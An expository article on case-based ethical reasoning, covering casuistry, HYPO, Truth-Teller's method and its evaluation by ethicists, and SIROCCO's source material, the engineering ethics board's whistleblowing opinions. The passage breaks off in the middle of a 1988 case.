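# Ethical reasoning by comparing expert-decided cases: Truth-Teller, SIROCCO and their successors

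## What does it mean to decide an ethical question by comparing cases?

Truth-Teller and SIROCCO are computer programs that help people think about ethical problems by comparing cases. Bruce McLaren and Kevin Ashley built them at the University of Pittsburgh. Truth-Teller (1995) takes two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth and explains how they are alike and how they differ. SIROCCO (1999 to 2003) takes a problem in engineering ethics and retrieves relevant past decisions of a professional ethics board and relevant parts of the profession's written code. Both programs belong to a branch of artificial intelligence called case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by retrieving similar past cases and comparing them with it. The ethical method behind them, called casuistry, is much older than computers.

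### A dilemma and two clearer cases

One dilemma given to the program in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (McLaren and Ashley, 1995) concerns Victor, a young lawyer who runs his own practice. A client needs a complex legal transaction of a kind that Victor has never done, and he must decide whether to tell the client so.

A rule such as "professionals must be honest" is little help here, because the client has not asked and Victor has not lied. Another approach is to compare his situation with other cases. Suppose a surgeon is about to perform a dangerous operation for the first time, unsupervised, on a patient who assumes she has done it often. Almost everyone would agree that she should tell the patient. Now suppose an accountant is filling in a routine form that is new to him, and the worst possible mistake would mean only that his client needs a corrected form next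 month. Hardly anyone would think he has to tell the client that the form is new to him.

Victor's case falls between these two. His work is complex, like the surgeon's. He practises alone, so no senior colleague will catch an error, and the client is relying on him and might well go elsewhere if she knew. But nobody will die, and money can often repair a botched transaction. On balance his case looks closer to the surgeon's, so he should tell her. If an experienced partner checked every page, his case would be much closer to the accountant's. Someone who disagrees with the verdict has to point to a detail the comparison missed or offer a better comparison.

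### Casuistry and its revival

Casuistry is the ethical tradition that settles a hard case by comparing it with clearer ones. Jonsen (1995), in the encyclopedia entry *Casuistry*, traces it to Cicero, whose *On Duties* worked through cases where duty and advantage seemed to conflict. He then follows it through the medieval handbooks that told priests how much worse it was to kill from vengeance than from fear or ignorance. In 1556 the Spanish canon lawyer Martin Azpilcueta published a handbook for confessors that began with the obvious cases and moved on to the harder ones. The Jesuits adopted this arrangement and made it famous.

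Homicide is an example of this arrangement. The line begins with a vicious, unprovoked attack on someone who has done no harm, where the prohibition on killing plainly holds. Further along, the innocent person kills the attacker in self-defence, which is an exception to the prohibition. The first case is a paradigm case, meaning that nearly everyone agrees on the right answer, so other cases can be compared with it. Casuists claimed to be highly certain about paradigm cases and less certain about cases further from them.

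The method then acquired a bad reputation. Leading Jesuits held that a person could act in good conscience on any position backed by solid arguments and respected authors, and critics replied that a clever casuist could always find some. Blaise Pascal's *Provincial Letters* of 1656 gave this accusation lasting influence. The word "casuistry" dates from that century and began as an insult. The complaint is serious, because anyone with a large enough collection of cases can probably find one that supports the answer he wanted.

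Albert Jonsen and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin set out to rescue the method in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). Both had worked with a commission that the US Congress set up to write ethical guidelines for research on human subjects. According to Gaffney's 1990 review of the book, the eleven commissioners came from very different backgrounds and agreed on most of their practical recommendations, but disagreed about the principles behind them. Jonsen and Toulmin concluded that moral understanding lies first of all in recognising typical examples of cruelty, fairness, lying and so on. They defined casuistry as the analysis of moral issues by "procedures of reasoning based on paradigms and analogies", which leads to expert opinion about whether an obligation exists and how strict it is. The definition includes rules and maxims, but these hold with certainty only in typical circumstances.

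Gaffney objects that Jonsen and Toulmin treat the commissioners' consensus as correct without giving any reason to think so. That objection seems right, since eleven people can agree and be wrong. The commission also used principles, and Beauchamp (1994), in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics*, notes that it eventually published three of them: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. The commission's experience still supports the more modest claim that people can often settle a case before they agree on the theory that would justify the decision. A program like Truth-Teller requires only this claim, though philosophers still dispute whether comparing cases implicitly relies on principles.

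Gaffney also doubts that the method reaches very far beyond individual decisions. A doctor can look for similar patients, but a legislature redesigning how a country pays for hospitals has few close precedents, and Gaffney thinks it has to reason from broad principles. Truth-Teller and SIROCCO both deal only with individual decisions, where this doubt does not apply.

### Strong's five steps

"Compare it with clearer cases" is too vague an instruction for a programmer. Carson Strong, a medical ethicist, published something more definite in 1988, and McLaren and Ashley set out his steps as follows:

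1. Identify the middle-level principles and the duties of particular roles that bear on the situation.
2. Identify the courses of action that are open.
3. Identify the morally relevant ways in which cases of this type can differ. Strong calls these factors, and looking at other cases of the type helps to find them.
4. For each option, find a paradigm case, real or hypothetical, in which that option would be justifiable, and name the middle-level principle that would justify it.
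5. Compare the case at hand with the paradigms, and determine which it is closest to in terms of the factors.

A middle-level principle is narrower than "do good" and broader than a verdict on one case. McLaren and Ashley apply one to Victor's case, the principle that a professional on whom someone depends should disclose inexperience. The surgeon and the accountant are the paradigms that step 4 requires, one for each option. Jonsen instead works outward from a single paradigm along a line of cases. Strong's version requires the reasoner to make a reasonable argument for the option she is inclined to reject, which offers some protection against Pascal's complaint.

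Most of the difficulty is in step 5. Strong supplies no weights for the factors, so there is no way to measure which case is "closest", and three factors on one side do not automatically outweigh one on the other. McLaren and Ashley took the whole procedure as a model to work toward, but Truth-Teller implements only the kind of comparison that step 5 requires.

Even people with training do not always reason this way. In *Ethical Reasoning Strategies and Their Relation to Case-Based Instruction*, Ashley and Keefer (1996) gave twelve dilemmas about disclosing information to fourteen high-school students and six graduate students in medical ethics. In one dilemma, Dr. Lewis believes an elderly patient needs a longer rest from her demanding family than the three hospital days that Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, will pay for. He must decide whether to report that her condition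 is more serious than it is. One graduate student answered no, because that would cheat everybody who pays for the system and because a difficult family is a problem for social services. Another began with what a doctor owes a patient and looked for alternatives, such as a hospital fund for free care, a nursing home away from the family, or a different but accurate diagnosis that would cover a longer stay. That student would accept the false report only if all of these failed.

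Ashley and Keefer classify the second answer as reasoning from the obligations of a role, not as case comparison in the strict sense, though they add that people learn what those obligations mean from typical situations. The first answer is quicker and may well be right, but it relies on a single principle to settle the question, with little attention to the patient.

### Why the principle does not settle the case

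McLaren and Ashley describe practical ethics, along with law, as a weak analytic domain, meaning that people have to justify their decisions with arguments or explanations but cannot derive the correct answer by deduction or formal proof. McLaren's later chapter *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011) gives two reasons why this is true of ethics. Ethical principles are too abstract to apply easily by formal deduction, and philosophers have never agreed on a theory. A programmer could choose the theory of Aristotle, Kant, Bentham or Mill, but would need simplifying assumptions and a good deal of personal interpretation to turn it into code.

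Bribery illustrates the first problem. Engineers agree that taking bribes is wrong, but, as Texas A&M University (2017) points out in a teaching case, they must still work out which gifts are bribes. One approach is an intensional definition, which states the conditions under which a term applies. Suppose a bribe is something of value offered to a person in a position of trust in order to influence that person's judgment. A supplier's plastic pen then appears to be a bribe, because it has some value and the supplier surely hopes it will influence the engineer. A week of golf that arrives after the engineer has signed the contract appears not to be one, because there is no judgment left to influence. Both results look wrong. The definition could require "substantial" value and cover future contracts, but then somebody has to decide what counts as substantial for this engineer in this industry,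 and how remote a future contract may be. Each revision adds another term that needs interpreting. Lawyers call such terms open-textured.

An extensional definition lists the instances to which people have applied the term. The golf trip goes on the list of bribes and the pen on the list of acceptable gifts, perhaps with reasons, and the next gift is judged by the items it most resembles. This approach also has weaknesses, since somebody had to judge the listed cases and a new gift may resemble nothing on either list. Still, an engineer who reads twenty decided cases about gifts will know more about what "bribe" means in her profession than one who reads only the sentence in the code. The Texas A&M case recommends casuistry for this problem and likens the casuist to a common-law judge, who cites the similarities and differences between past cases and the present one.

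### What HYPO contributed

Judges were also the model for the first programs of this kind. The doctrine of *stare decisis* requires courts in the Anglo-American tradition to decide similar cases similarly, but it does not specify how to determine similarity. Rissland, Ashley and Branting (2006), in *Case-based reasoning and law*, argue that similarity can depend on one's viewpoint and on the outcome one wants. Bench-Capon, in *HYPO'S Legacy*, recalls a famous line of cases in which courts found a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn relevantly similar to an automobile. The courts grouped them because each was dangerous without looking dangerous, even though they are not alike in any everyday sense.

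HYPO was Ashley's doctoral project with Edwina Rissland at the University of Massachusetts, which he finished in 1988. Rissland and colleagues call it the first true case-based reasoning system in law. It dealt with trade secrets: has the defendant wrongly taken confidential information from the plaintiff? Ashley gave it 33 cases and described them with 13 dimensions. A dimension is an aspect of the facts that matters legally and that favours one side more and more as it changes. One of them is the number of outsiders to whom the plaintiff had disclosed the secret. With no disclosures the plaintiff's position is at its strongest, and each further disclosure weakens it. (The simpler-sounding term "factors", which many later programs use, came in with HYPO's successor CATO.)

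Ashley used dimensions to define which precedents are most "on point". If $D(p)$ is the set of dimensions that a precedent $p$ shares with the new case, then $p$ is more on point than another precedent $q$ when $D(q) \subsetneq D(p)$, that is, when $p$ shares every dimension that $q$ shares and at least one more. Sharing a larger number of dimensions is not enough. In Bench-Capon's example, the new case is a dispute over blind rivets between USM and Marson Fastener. The precedent *Space Aero* shares three dimensions with it and *Automated Systems* shares two, but neither precedent outranks the other because the two are not both among the three.

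HYPO uses this ordering to produce an argument in three moves. For the plaintiff, it cites *Space Aero*, which the plaintiff won. For the defendant, it replies that USM had disclosed its secrets to outsiders while the plaintiff in *Space Aero* had not, and it cites *Automated Systems*, which the defendant won, as a counterexample. The plaintiff's rebuttal might distinguish the counterexample in turn or cite a precedent in which a plaintiff with an equally bad weakness still won. Both sides draw on the same 33 cases. Pascal thought this kind of flexibility disreputable in the casuists, but HYPO always includes the opponent's response.

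A statistical method could treat the cases as points in a space with 13 dimensions and draw the line between winners and losers. Bench-Capon gives two reasons for not doing this. Such methods would have needed hundreds or thousands of cases, far more than a doctoral student in the 1980s could analyse by hand. Lawyers also plainly do not reason that way, and the purpose was to model how they do. The second reason still holds, but the first has lost much of its force, and Bench-Capon himself observes that researchers now tend to use machine learning for large collections of cases.

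### From law to ethics

Ashley had moved to Pittsburgh by 1989, and there he and McLaren applied the approach to ethics, where it is harder to use. Ashley and Keefer describe case-based reasoning about disclosure dilemmas as less formalized and more controversial than legal argument. Ethics also has no court to set precedents, which here means past cases that a body with some authority has decided and given reasons for. Nobody has ruled on Victor's case, for example. Truth-Teller therefore compares dilemmas that have no official answers. SIROCCO needed a field with something like a court, and engineering has one in its ethics board.

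McLaren and Ashley meant both programs to inform a person's judgment. Truth-Teller lays out reasons for and against telling the truth and leaves the decision to Victor. Rissland and colleagues similarly describe SIROCCO as retrieving cases and principles "to help the user evaluate the new case".

Truth-Teller and SIROCCO keep their cases and compare new problems with them. MedEthEx and GenEth, which Michael and Susan Anderson built later, infer a general principle from experts' verdicts on cases and then apply it to new ones. A reward model, a neural network that AI companies use to train chatbots toward answers people prefer, learns a scoring function from many human judgments and no longer uses those judgments after training.

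## How does Truth-Teller compare two dilemmas, and how did ethicists rate it?

Truth-Teller takes a pair of dilemmas and prints several paragraphs of English comparing them. The paragraphs cover the reasons for and against telling the truth that both cases share, any shared reasons that are stronger in one case, and the reasons that apply to only one. McLaren and Ashley's full worked example pairs Victor, the lawyer with a transaction he has never handled, with Terry, a little league baseball coach. Halfway through the season, Terry discovers that his star player, Sammie, is three months too old to play, and he must decide whether to ignore it.

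Victor and Terry each know something that somebody else would want to know, and each stands to gain by keeping quiet. The cases otherwise look quite different, since Victor's involves a paying client who may lose money and Terry's involves a children's sports league. A human reader notices the similarity at once, but Truth-Teller has to find it in a description that somebody has prepared.

### What goes into the program

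Cases are entered into Truth-Teller as symbols because a machine handles those more easily than natural language, according to *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020). Each case becomes a semantic network, a diagram in which labelled links connect labelled items. The network contains the people involved, their relationships, the actions open to the person making the decision, and the reasons for each action.

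Each person in a dilemma has one of three fixed roles. The "truth teller" is the person who must decide whether to tell the truth, even if he ends up lying. The "truth receiver" is the person who would hear the truth, and anyone else the decision affects is an "affected other". In Victor's case, the receiver is his client. In Terry's case, the receiver is the league authority, and the affected others are Sammie, Sammie's teammates and the players on opposing teams.

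McLaren and Ashley drew up a taxonomy of about 80 relationship types. Some are as specific as being somebody's attorney. Others are broader, such as familial, commercial and acquaintance relationships, or more abstract, such as high-trust, minimal-trust and authority relationships. The abstract types let the program infer facts that the description doesn't state. For example, once the description records that Victor is his client's attorney, the program can infer that the client is entitled to expect a great deal of him.

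In every case, one possible action is to tell the truth and another is not to tell it. For Victor and Terry, not telling it means staying silent, but in some other cases it means lying outright. Some cases also offer a third action. For example, Rick knows that his father is having an affair and wonders whether to tell his mother, but he could talk to his father first.

A reason, for the program, is any rationale for an action, and it does not have to be a noble one. The two descriptions contain these:

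| | Victor | Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons to tell the truth | The client's right to know that a professional is inexperienced; the client's right to information as a consumer; avoiding an unknown future harm to the client; winning goodwill that may benefit Victor later | Setting an example of honesty for the children; upholding the rules of the game, for the sake of the other teams |
| Reasons to stay silent | Financial gain; professional status and opportunities | A competitive advantage for Terry, Sammie and the team; sparing Sammie distress |

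McLaren and Ashley arranged the possible reasons in a hierarchy that they took from the philosopher Sissela Bok's book *Lying*, first published in 1978. At the top are four general reasons: fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm. Every other reason descends from one of these. The client's right to know about inexperience comes under fairness, for example, and financial gain comes under producing benefit. (Whether such a hierarchy is already a set of moral principles is open to argument.)

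Bok holds that there is a strong presumption against lying, which circumstances can sometimes overcome. Fullinwider retells her argument in *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*. If people did not generally tell the truth, nobody could learn even simple things from other people or from books, so everyone gains from general honesty. A liar depends on this honesty, since a lie works only on people who expect the truth, but she leaves it to others to maintain it. Unless she can explain why she alone deserves an exemption, she ought to do her part.

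Bok says that a person deciding whether the presumption against lying can be overridden should ask whether there are truthful alternatives, what her relationship is to the person she would deceive, and what the arguments are on each side. She should also ask what good and harm the lie would do, and how it would affect the practice of truthfulness in general. Much of Truth-Teller's input corresponds to these questions. The list of actions can include alternatives, the taxonomy covers relationships, and the reasons cover benefits, harms and arguments.

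Bok then says that the would-be liar should try her reasoning out on other people, including people unlike herself, because anyone planning a lie easily persuades herself that the cause is good. Truth-Teller has no such step. The closest it comes is recording who benefits from each reason, which at least makes it obvious that both of Victor's reasons for silence benefit only Victor.

### Aligning the two cases

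Truth-Teller compares two cases in four phases. In the first, alignment, it matches the reasons, relationships and actions of one case with their counterparts in the other, and marks whatever has no counterpart.

Actions are easy to match, since telling the truth is the same action in both cases. No reason on Victor's list is identical to one on Terry's, so the program looks for matches higher up the hierarchy. It aligns Victor's two reasons about his client's right to information with Terry's reason about the rules of the game, because all three descend from fairness. Among the reasons for staying silent, it aligns Victor's money and status with Terry's competitive advantage, because they all fall under producing benefit.

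McLaren and Ashley call this an abstract match. It lets the program find a similarity between a law office and a baseball league, but the hierarchy has only four reasons at the top, so such matches are easy to find. For example, a surgeon's duty to a patient and a card player's duty to his opponents might both fall under fairness.

Terry's wish to set an example for the children matches nothing in Victor's case at any level, so the program labels it a distinction, meaning a reason that only one of the two cases has.

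### Deciding which reason is stronger

In the second phase, qualification, the program attaches labels that make a reason count for more or less. It first labels each reason without regard to the other case. One label is criticality, which is high when something grave, such as a life, is at stake. Other labels record whether the reason is altruistic, whether an ethical principle supports it, and how much trust and duty the relationship involves.

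Victor's duty to disclose his inexperience and Terry's duty to enforce the rules receive these labels:

| | Victor: disclose inexperience | Terry: enforce the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality | average | average |
| Trust | high | average |
| Duty | high | average |
| Altruistic | yes | yes |
| Principled | yes | yes |

Criticality is average in both cases because neither story mentions a grave consequence. Both reasons are altruistic, since one benefits the client and the other the opposing players. The labels for trust and duty differ because a client relies on a professional adviser in a way that opposing players do not normally rely on a coach.

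The program then compares the aligned reasons, using a rule that McLaren and Ashley state exactly. One reason is stronger than another if its criticality is higher, or if at least one of its qualifiers (trust, duty, altruism, principled) is stronger and none is weaker. In symbols, let $c(X)$ be the criticality of reason $X$ and let $q_i(X)$ be its level on qualifier $i$. Then $X$ is stronger than $Y$ if and only if

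$$c(X) > c(Y) \quad \text{or} \quad \big[\, q_i(X) > q_i(Y) \text{ for some } i, \text{ and } q_j(X) \ge q_j(Y) \text{ for every } j \,\big].$$

Victor's and Terry's reasons are equally critical, so the first condition does not apply. Victor's reason meets the second condition because it is higher on trust and duty and equal on the other two. The program concludes that fairness is a stronger reason for telling the truth in Victor's case than in Terry's.

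The rule contains no weights, so nobody had to decide how many points a principle is worth or whether trust matters twice as much as altruism. It also prevents some double counting, because two advantages have no more effect than one. Victor's high trust and high duty both come from his being his client's professional adviser, and a system that added up points might have credited him twice for that one fact.

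However, the rule often cannot rank two reasons. Suppose Victor wanted to disclose his inexperience only to protect himself from a later lawsuit. His reason might still be higher on trust and duty, but it would be lower on altruism, so neither his reason nor Terry's would count as stronger. HYPO, which ranks legal precedents, similarly leaves some pairs unranked. This seems right when nobody knows how to trade trust against altruism, but it makes the program least useful when each side has something the other lacks, and those are usually the cases people find hard.

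The rule as printed can also contradict itself. Suppose one reason is more critical, while a second is higher on trust and no lower on any other qualifier. Each reason is then stronger than the other, the first reason by the first condition and the second reason by the second condition. Presumably the program checks criticality first and uses the other qualifiers only to break ties, but the printed rule does not include that restriction. If the program does work that way, criticality outweighs all the other qualifiers combined, and a purely selfish reason with a life at stake would outrank any reason of trust, duty or principle where no life is at stake.

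The list of qualifiers also omits lying. Bok's presumption is specifically against lies, and many people would forgive Victor for staying silent but not for falsely claiming ten years of experience. The program records whether he would be lying or staying silent, but the strength rule doesn't use that information.

Besides the fairness match, the program marks setting an example for the children as a reason found only in Terry's case. It also labels Terry's telling the truth "fully principled", because an ethical principle supports both of his reasons. Victor's telling the truth is not fully principled, because one of his four reasons is to win goodwill for his own later benefit, and no principle supports that.

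### Choosing what to emphasise

By this point the program has more material than a reader would want. The third phase, marshaling, selects what to put into the comparison and what to put first. It begins by assigning the pair of cases to one of five comparison contexts:

1. **Comparable dilemmas, by similar reasons.** The cases have similar reasons, whether identical or abstractly matched, both for telling the truth and for not telling it.
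2. **Comparable dilemmas, by similar criticality.** The possible consequences are critical in both cases.
3. **Comparable reasons.** The cases share one or more reasons for telling the truth, or for not telling it, but not for both.
4. **Incomparable dilemmas, by different reasons.** The cases have no similar reasons for the same action.
5. **Incomparable dilemmas, by different criticality.** The possible consequences are much graver in one case than in the other.

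Victor's and Terry's cases belong to the first context, since the program has matched fairness on one side and benefit on the other. In this context it gives the similarities first, then anything that supports an argument that one man has the better case for telling the truth. The fairness match appears in both parts because both men have a reason of fairness, but Victor's is stronger.

The last phase, interpretation, turns the selected material into prose. It uses an augmented transition network, a kind of flow chart in which following an arrow can trigger an action, such as producing a sentence. Each comparison context has its own part of the chart, so the context determines how the text is organized as well as what it contains.

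The text for Victor and Terry opens by calling their dilemmas similar, and names fairness and benefit as the general reasons they share. It then argues in both directions. On Victor's side it has a single point, that fairness is stronger in his case because of the trust and duty between him and his client. On Terry's side it has four:

- He can set an example of honesty for the children.
- His reason for keeping quiet is weaker, because the competitive advantage is probably small.
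- His reasons for telling the truth are all principled, while Victor's are not.
- His reasons for telling the truth are all altruistic, while Victor has a selfish one.

The program does not add up these points, which would favor Terry four to one. Such a tally would be misleading, because the third and fourth points both depend on Victor's hope of winning goodwill. The strength rule avoids this kind of double counting, but it occurs again here. It is also odd to count the goodwill against Victor, since it gives him one more reason to disclose and takes away none of the others. A selfish motive may mean that he deserves less praise for being honest, but it is hard to see why it should weaken the case for being honest.

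The printed comparison also omits Sammie's distress, which is Terry's only unselfish reason for silence. It omits the unknown harm that, according to the description, might come to Victor's client. This harm is probably the most important consideration for the client. Terry has no comparable reason for telling the truth, so one would expect the program to treat the harm as a distinction that strengthens Victor's case for doing so, as it treated the example for the children in Terry's case.

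Victor can learn from the comparison that fairness gives him a stronger reason to speak than it gives Terry, but not whether his reasons for speaking outweigh his reasons for silence. The comparison would be the same whether both men were obliged to tell the truth or neither was. It would help much more if Terry's case were a paradigm. Suppose everybody agreed that Terry must report Sammie's age. If Victor's reasons for disclosure were at least as strong as Terry's, and his reasons for silence no stronger, then Victor would have to disclose too. Strong's procedure uses paradigms in this way, but Truth-Teller accepts any two dilemmas and cannot mark either as settled.

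### Victor and the murderer

The effect of the comparison context is clearest when Victor's case stays the same and the other case changes. In another of McLaren and Ashley's examples, Josh meets a man he recognises from the newspaper as a murderer on the run. The man has killed two of his three ex-wives, and he asks Josh where the third, Josh's neighbour Judy, lives.

This time the program selects the fifth context, incomparable because of criticality. The text opens with the difference instead of the similarities. It describes the consequences of Josh's decision as life-critical and the two dilemmas as hard to compare. It then lists Josh's reasons for not telling the truth, which are the danger to Judy's life and the distress that her murder would cause her family. Victor's six reasons follow, described as far less critical. The program does not argue which man has the better case for telling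 the truth, because it has classified the cases as too different for that comparison to be useful.

The unknown harm to the client, which was missing from the comparison with Terry, appears here. The program has selected different parts of the same description of Victor's case for a different purpose. This is what McLaren and Ashley mean by sensitivity to context, and it is a real improvement on printing the same list of Victor's reasons every time. It is less clear how the program chooses a context when a pair fits more than one. Judging by the reasons in the printed text, Victor and Josh have no similar reasons for the same action, so they would fit the fourth context as well as the fifth. Putting the difference in criticality first seems sensible, since anybody would mention a life at stake first.

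Josh's dilemma is a modern version of a famous one. In *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026) revisit the 1790s dispute between Benjamin Constant and Immanuel Kant over whether one may lie to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding. Constant held that people owe the truth only to those who have a right to it, and that a murderer has lost that right. Kant allowed no exception, even for a murderer. He added that a liar is answerable for any harm that results from the lie, because a speaker controls whether he is sincere but not whether what he says turns out to be true.

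Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, which Icard and colleagues use in simplified form as their test case, illustrates that last point. Pablo, a prisoner in the Spanish Civil War, has to tell his interrogators where his comrade Ramon is hiding. He believes that Ramon is at his family's house. He first says Madrid, which is false and protects Ramon. When they press him again, he says the cemetery, also meaning to deceive them, but by coincidence Ramon is there, and the interrogators find and kill him.

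The program that Icard and colleagues built works out what each moral theory implies about such statements. If Pablo has no better option, such as staying silent, their version of Kant's theory forbids everything he could say, because an honest answer would help the killers and a lie would break the duty to be honest. Their two versions of Constant's position permit both lies, and so does a theory that judges by expected consequences. A theory that judges by actual consequences permits only the lie about Madrid.

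Truth-Teller, by contrast, names no theory in Josh's case and does not tell him to lie. This is a strength as long as people disagree about the theory, and hardly anyone needs a program to decide Josh's case. But Pablo's second lie also reveals a limit in how Truth-Teller describes a case. Josh might send the murderer to a house he believes is empty and find that Judy had just gone there. Truth-Teller cannot take this possibility into account, because the reasons in Josh's semantic network are fixed before the comparison starts and the program does not work out what would follow if a fact were different.

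Icard and colleagues also observe that machine ethics researchers have studied lying and truth-telling much less systematically than physical actions, such as diverting a runaway trolley. Truth-Teller, built three decades before their paper, is an exception.

### What the ethicists thought

McLaren and Ashley tested the program by asking five experts in ethics to grade its comparisons. The experts marked each text from 1 to 10 for reasonableness, completeness and sensitivity to context. For reasonableness, 10 meant very reasonable and sophisticated and 1 meant wrong-headed. McLaren and Ashley asked the experts to mark as they would mark short answers by college undergraduates, and to ignore clumsy wording unless it badly damaged the substance.

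In the first experiment, the experts graded 22 texts. Truth-Teller had produced 20 of them from pairs of cases chosen at random, and a graduate student in medical ethics and a law professor had written the other two. The experts knew that the program had written some texts and people had written others, but not how many of each or which were which. In the second experiment, they graded five comparisons between Victor's case and five different cases, including Terry's and Josh's, and gave a single set of marks for all five.

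| Mean score | Reasonableness | Completeness | Context sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 program texts, random pairs | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 2 human texts | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| 5 program texts on Victor, graded as a set | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

The human texts scored between 1.5 and 1.9 points higher than Truth-Teller's in the first experiment. Much of that gap comes from one human text, which got the highest scores on all three scales (9.0, 8.8 and 8.8). There were only two human texts, so the other must have scored about 7.4, 6.6 and 6.8. The program's texts averaged only 0.4 points below this second human text on completeness, and two of the program's twenty texts beat it on all three scales.

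The gap between the human and program scores is weak evidence either way, because two texts are far too few to represent human performance, as McLaren and Ashley acknowledge. The people and the program also compared different pairs of cases, so the gap could be too large or too small depending on whose pairs were harder. The human texts set a high standard for a program that the experts were marking like an undergraduate, since a law professor and a graduate student in medical ethics wrote them. McLaren and Ashley wanted to know whether the output was "within range" of what people produce, and to find out what to improve. They conclude that the program is somewhat successful, which is about as much as the scores support.

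The higher marks in the second experiment are harder to interpret. McLaren and Ashley think that seeing one case compared with five others helped the experts recognise what the program was doing. This is plausible, because a reader cannot tell from a single comparison whether the program would have written something different about another pair. The mark for context sensitivity also rose the most, from the lowest of the three to the highest, which fits this explanation. But Victor's case may just have been one that the program handled well, and people may mark a set of comparisons more generously than individual ones. Each mean also rests on only five marks, one from each expert, and there was no set written by humans for comparison.

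Neither experiment tested whether the comparisons help anyone make a decision. McLaren and Ashley also did not test whether the scores fell when they removed one component, such as the strength rule. An expert might have given a 6 to a plain list of each man's reasons, and then most of the credit would belong to whoever wrote the descriptions.

Some of the graders also had links to the project. The five were Reidar Lie, James L. Nelson, Matt Keefer, Ross Parham and Carson Strong. McLaren and Ashley had taken Strong's procedure as a model, so he was well placed to judge whether the program's comparisons were of the kind his method needs, but he might also have been inclined to like a program that reasons in his way. Keefer worked closely with Ashley, and they published their study of students' reasoning the following year. There is no sign that Strong or Keefer marked generously, and the paper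 does not give individual graders' marks, but five graders from outside the project would have been more convincing.

The experts' written comments are more informative than their marks. Several complained that the program's comparisons included no "what if" questions, which show which facts a judgment depends on. The program treats the facts of each case as fixed, while a person thinking about Victor's dilemma would soon wonder whether it would matter if the client had asked him directly. McLaren and Ashley accepted the criticism and said the program would need a more elaborate representation of actors, actions and reasons. They were considering adding factors similar to HYPO's dimensions.

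The experts also doubted the abstract matches. One objected that the program grouped professional status with financial gain under "producing benefit". McLaren and Ashley suggest that the hierarchy may need a more specific heading in between, such as selfish benefits from a job. They also suggest that people thinking about ethical dilemmas may normally look for exact matches between reasons, which would be a bigger problem for the program. If so, most people would find it too vague to be useful that Victor and Terry both have a reason of "fairness", and the program would have to rely on the underlying details. McLaren and Ashley leave open when, if ever, an abstract match is worth pointing out.

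## What do an engineering ethics board's opinions record?

A reader of Truth-Teller's output learns that Victor has a reason based on fairness, but still has to work out what a fair lawyer would do in his position. Engineers have the same problem with their written code of ethics. Its first principle, to put public safety first, doesn't specify what counts as a danger or how far an engineer must go to prevent one. Since 1954, a panel of engineers has answered such questions case by case, giving reasons, and SIROCCO draws on the published answers.

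### The Board and its Code

The panel is the Board of Ethical Review of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a US association. The society's president appoints the Board's seven members, all licensed engineers, and NSPE counts more than 650 opinions so far. In NSPE's reference guide (2021), the Code fills two pages, while the table of contents to the Board's opinions fills fourteen.

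Each numbered principle in the Code is called a code provision. Provision I.1 requires engineers to hold paramount the safety, health and welfare of the public, and provision II.4 requires them to act as faithful agents for each employer or client. An engineer whose employer wants to do something dangerous cannot easily follow both.

The Board's opinions have a standard form. They begin with the facts, in which people have names like Engineer A and Technician B, and then pose one or more questions. In the discussion that follows, the Board explains its reasoning and often cites its earlier cases. The opinion also lists the relevant code provisions and answers the questions in a conclusion.

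The Board has less authority than a court. It interprets only its own society's Code, and NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* warns that the opinions are not legal advice and that those from before 1980 may no longer be valid. NSPE also describes the cases as hypothetical, although the engineer in the first example below asked for a ruling himself. Whether or not the cases are real, the opinions present the facts as settled. The Board does not investigate whether the engineer was right about the technical problem in either of the two opinions below.

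### An engineer who objects to waste

NSPE's *Whistleblowing* (1982), Case 82-5, is about Engineer A, who reviews subcontractors' plans at a large company that does a lot of defense work. (The first two digits of a case number give the year.) He finds problems with one subcontractor's submissions and urges his superiors in writing to reject the work. He also wants some work redesigned because he thinks it will cost too much and take too long.

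Management disagrees. After more memoranda, his managers put a critical note in his personnel file, then place him on three months' probation and warn that they will dismiss him if his performance does not improve. He continues to insist that the company should hold subcontractors to the specifications, which he believes would save a lot of public money.

The question is whether he has an ethical obligation, or only a right, to keep pressing for a change or to report his concerns to the proper authority. The Board begins with two precedents. In Case 65-12, a group of engineers believed that a product was unsafe, and the Board found them justified in refusing to work on it, even though they would probably lose their jobs. In Case 61-10, engineers objected to the redesign of a commercial product that posed no danger to anyone. The Board called the redesign a business decision and found that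 the engineers were not entitled to question it on ethical grounds.

Engineer A's case falls between these. He doesn't allege any danger, which makes his complaint like the one about the commercial product, but the money at stake is the public's. The Board considered dismissing his case because nobody was in danger, but decided that this would be too narrow a reading for engineers whose work affects large public expenditures, because the Code also addresses public "welfare". It still refused to declare a general duty to continue such a campaign or take it to the public. It concluded that Engineer A has no obligation to continue, but has a right to do so "as a matter of personal conscience".

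That right presumably means only that he would not be acting unethically toward his employer by persisting. It gives him no protection, and the Board warned that whistleblowers may well lose their jobs.

The reasoning is also weak on why Engineer A has no duty to report the waste of public money. If such waste is a matter of public welfare, the duty would seem to apply, since the Board itself describes it as arising from danger to "public health, safety, and welfare". Perhaps waste can affect the public's welfare without endangering it, but the Board doesn't say so. The Code's text is little help, because the Board locates the word "welfare" in provision III.2.b, but the version NSPE now prints with the opinion doesn't contain the word, presumably because the society has revised it.

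### A city engineer and an overflowing pond

Six years later the Board relied on Case 82-5 to reach a much stricter result. Case 88-6, in NSPE's *Whistleblowing*, concerns a different Engineer A, the director of public works in a medium-sized city. Food processing plants there discharge large amounts of vegetable waste into the sewers during the canning season, which overlaps with the rainy season. She warns the city administrator that the disposal plant cannot handle the load, and suggests solutions. He replies that the city will face the problem when it comes, and orders her to discuss it only with him.

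She privately tells other city officials anyway. The administrator then puts a technician in charge of the whole sanitary system, places her on probation and threatens to fire her if she raises the matter again. She takes no further responsibility for the plant but secretly continues to advise the technician. That winter heavy storms fill the ponds, and it becomes obvious that waste will reach the river whether or not the city releases it deliberately. State law requires a report to the state water pollution authority.

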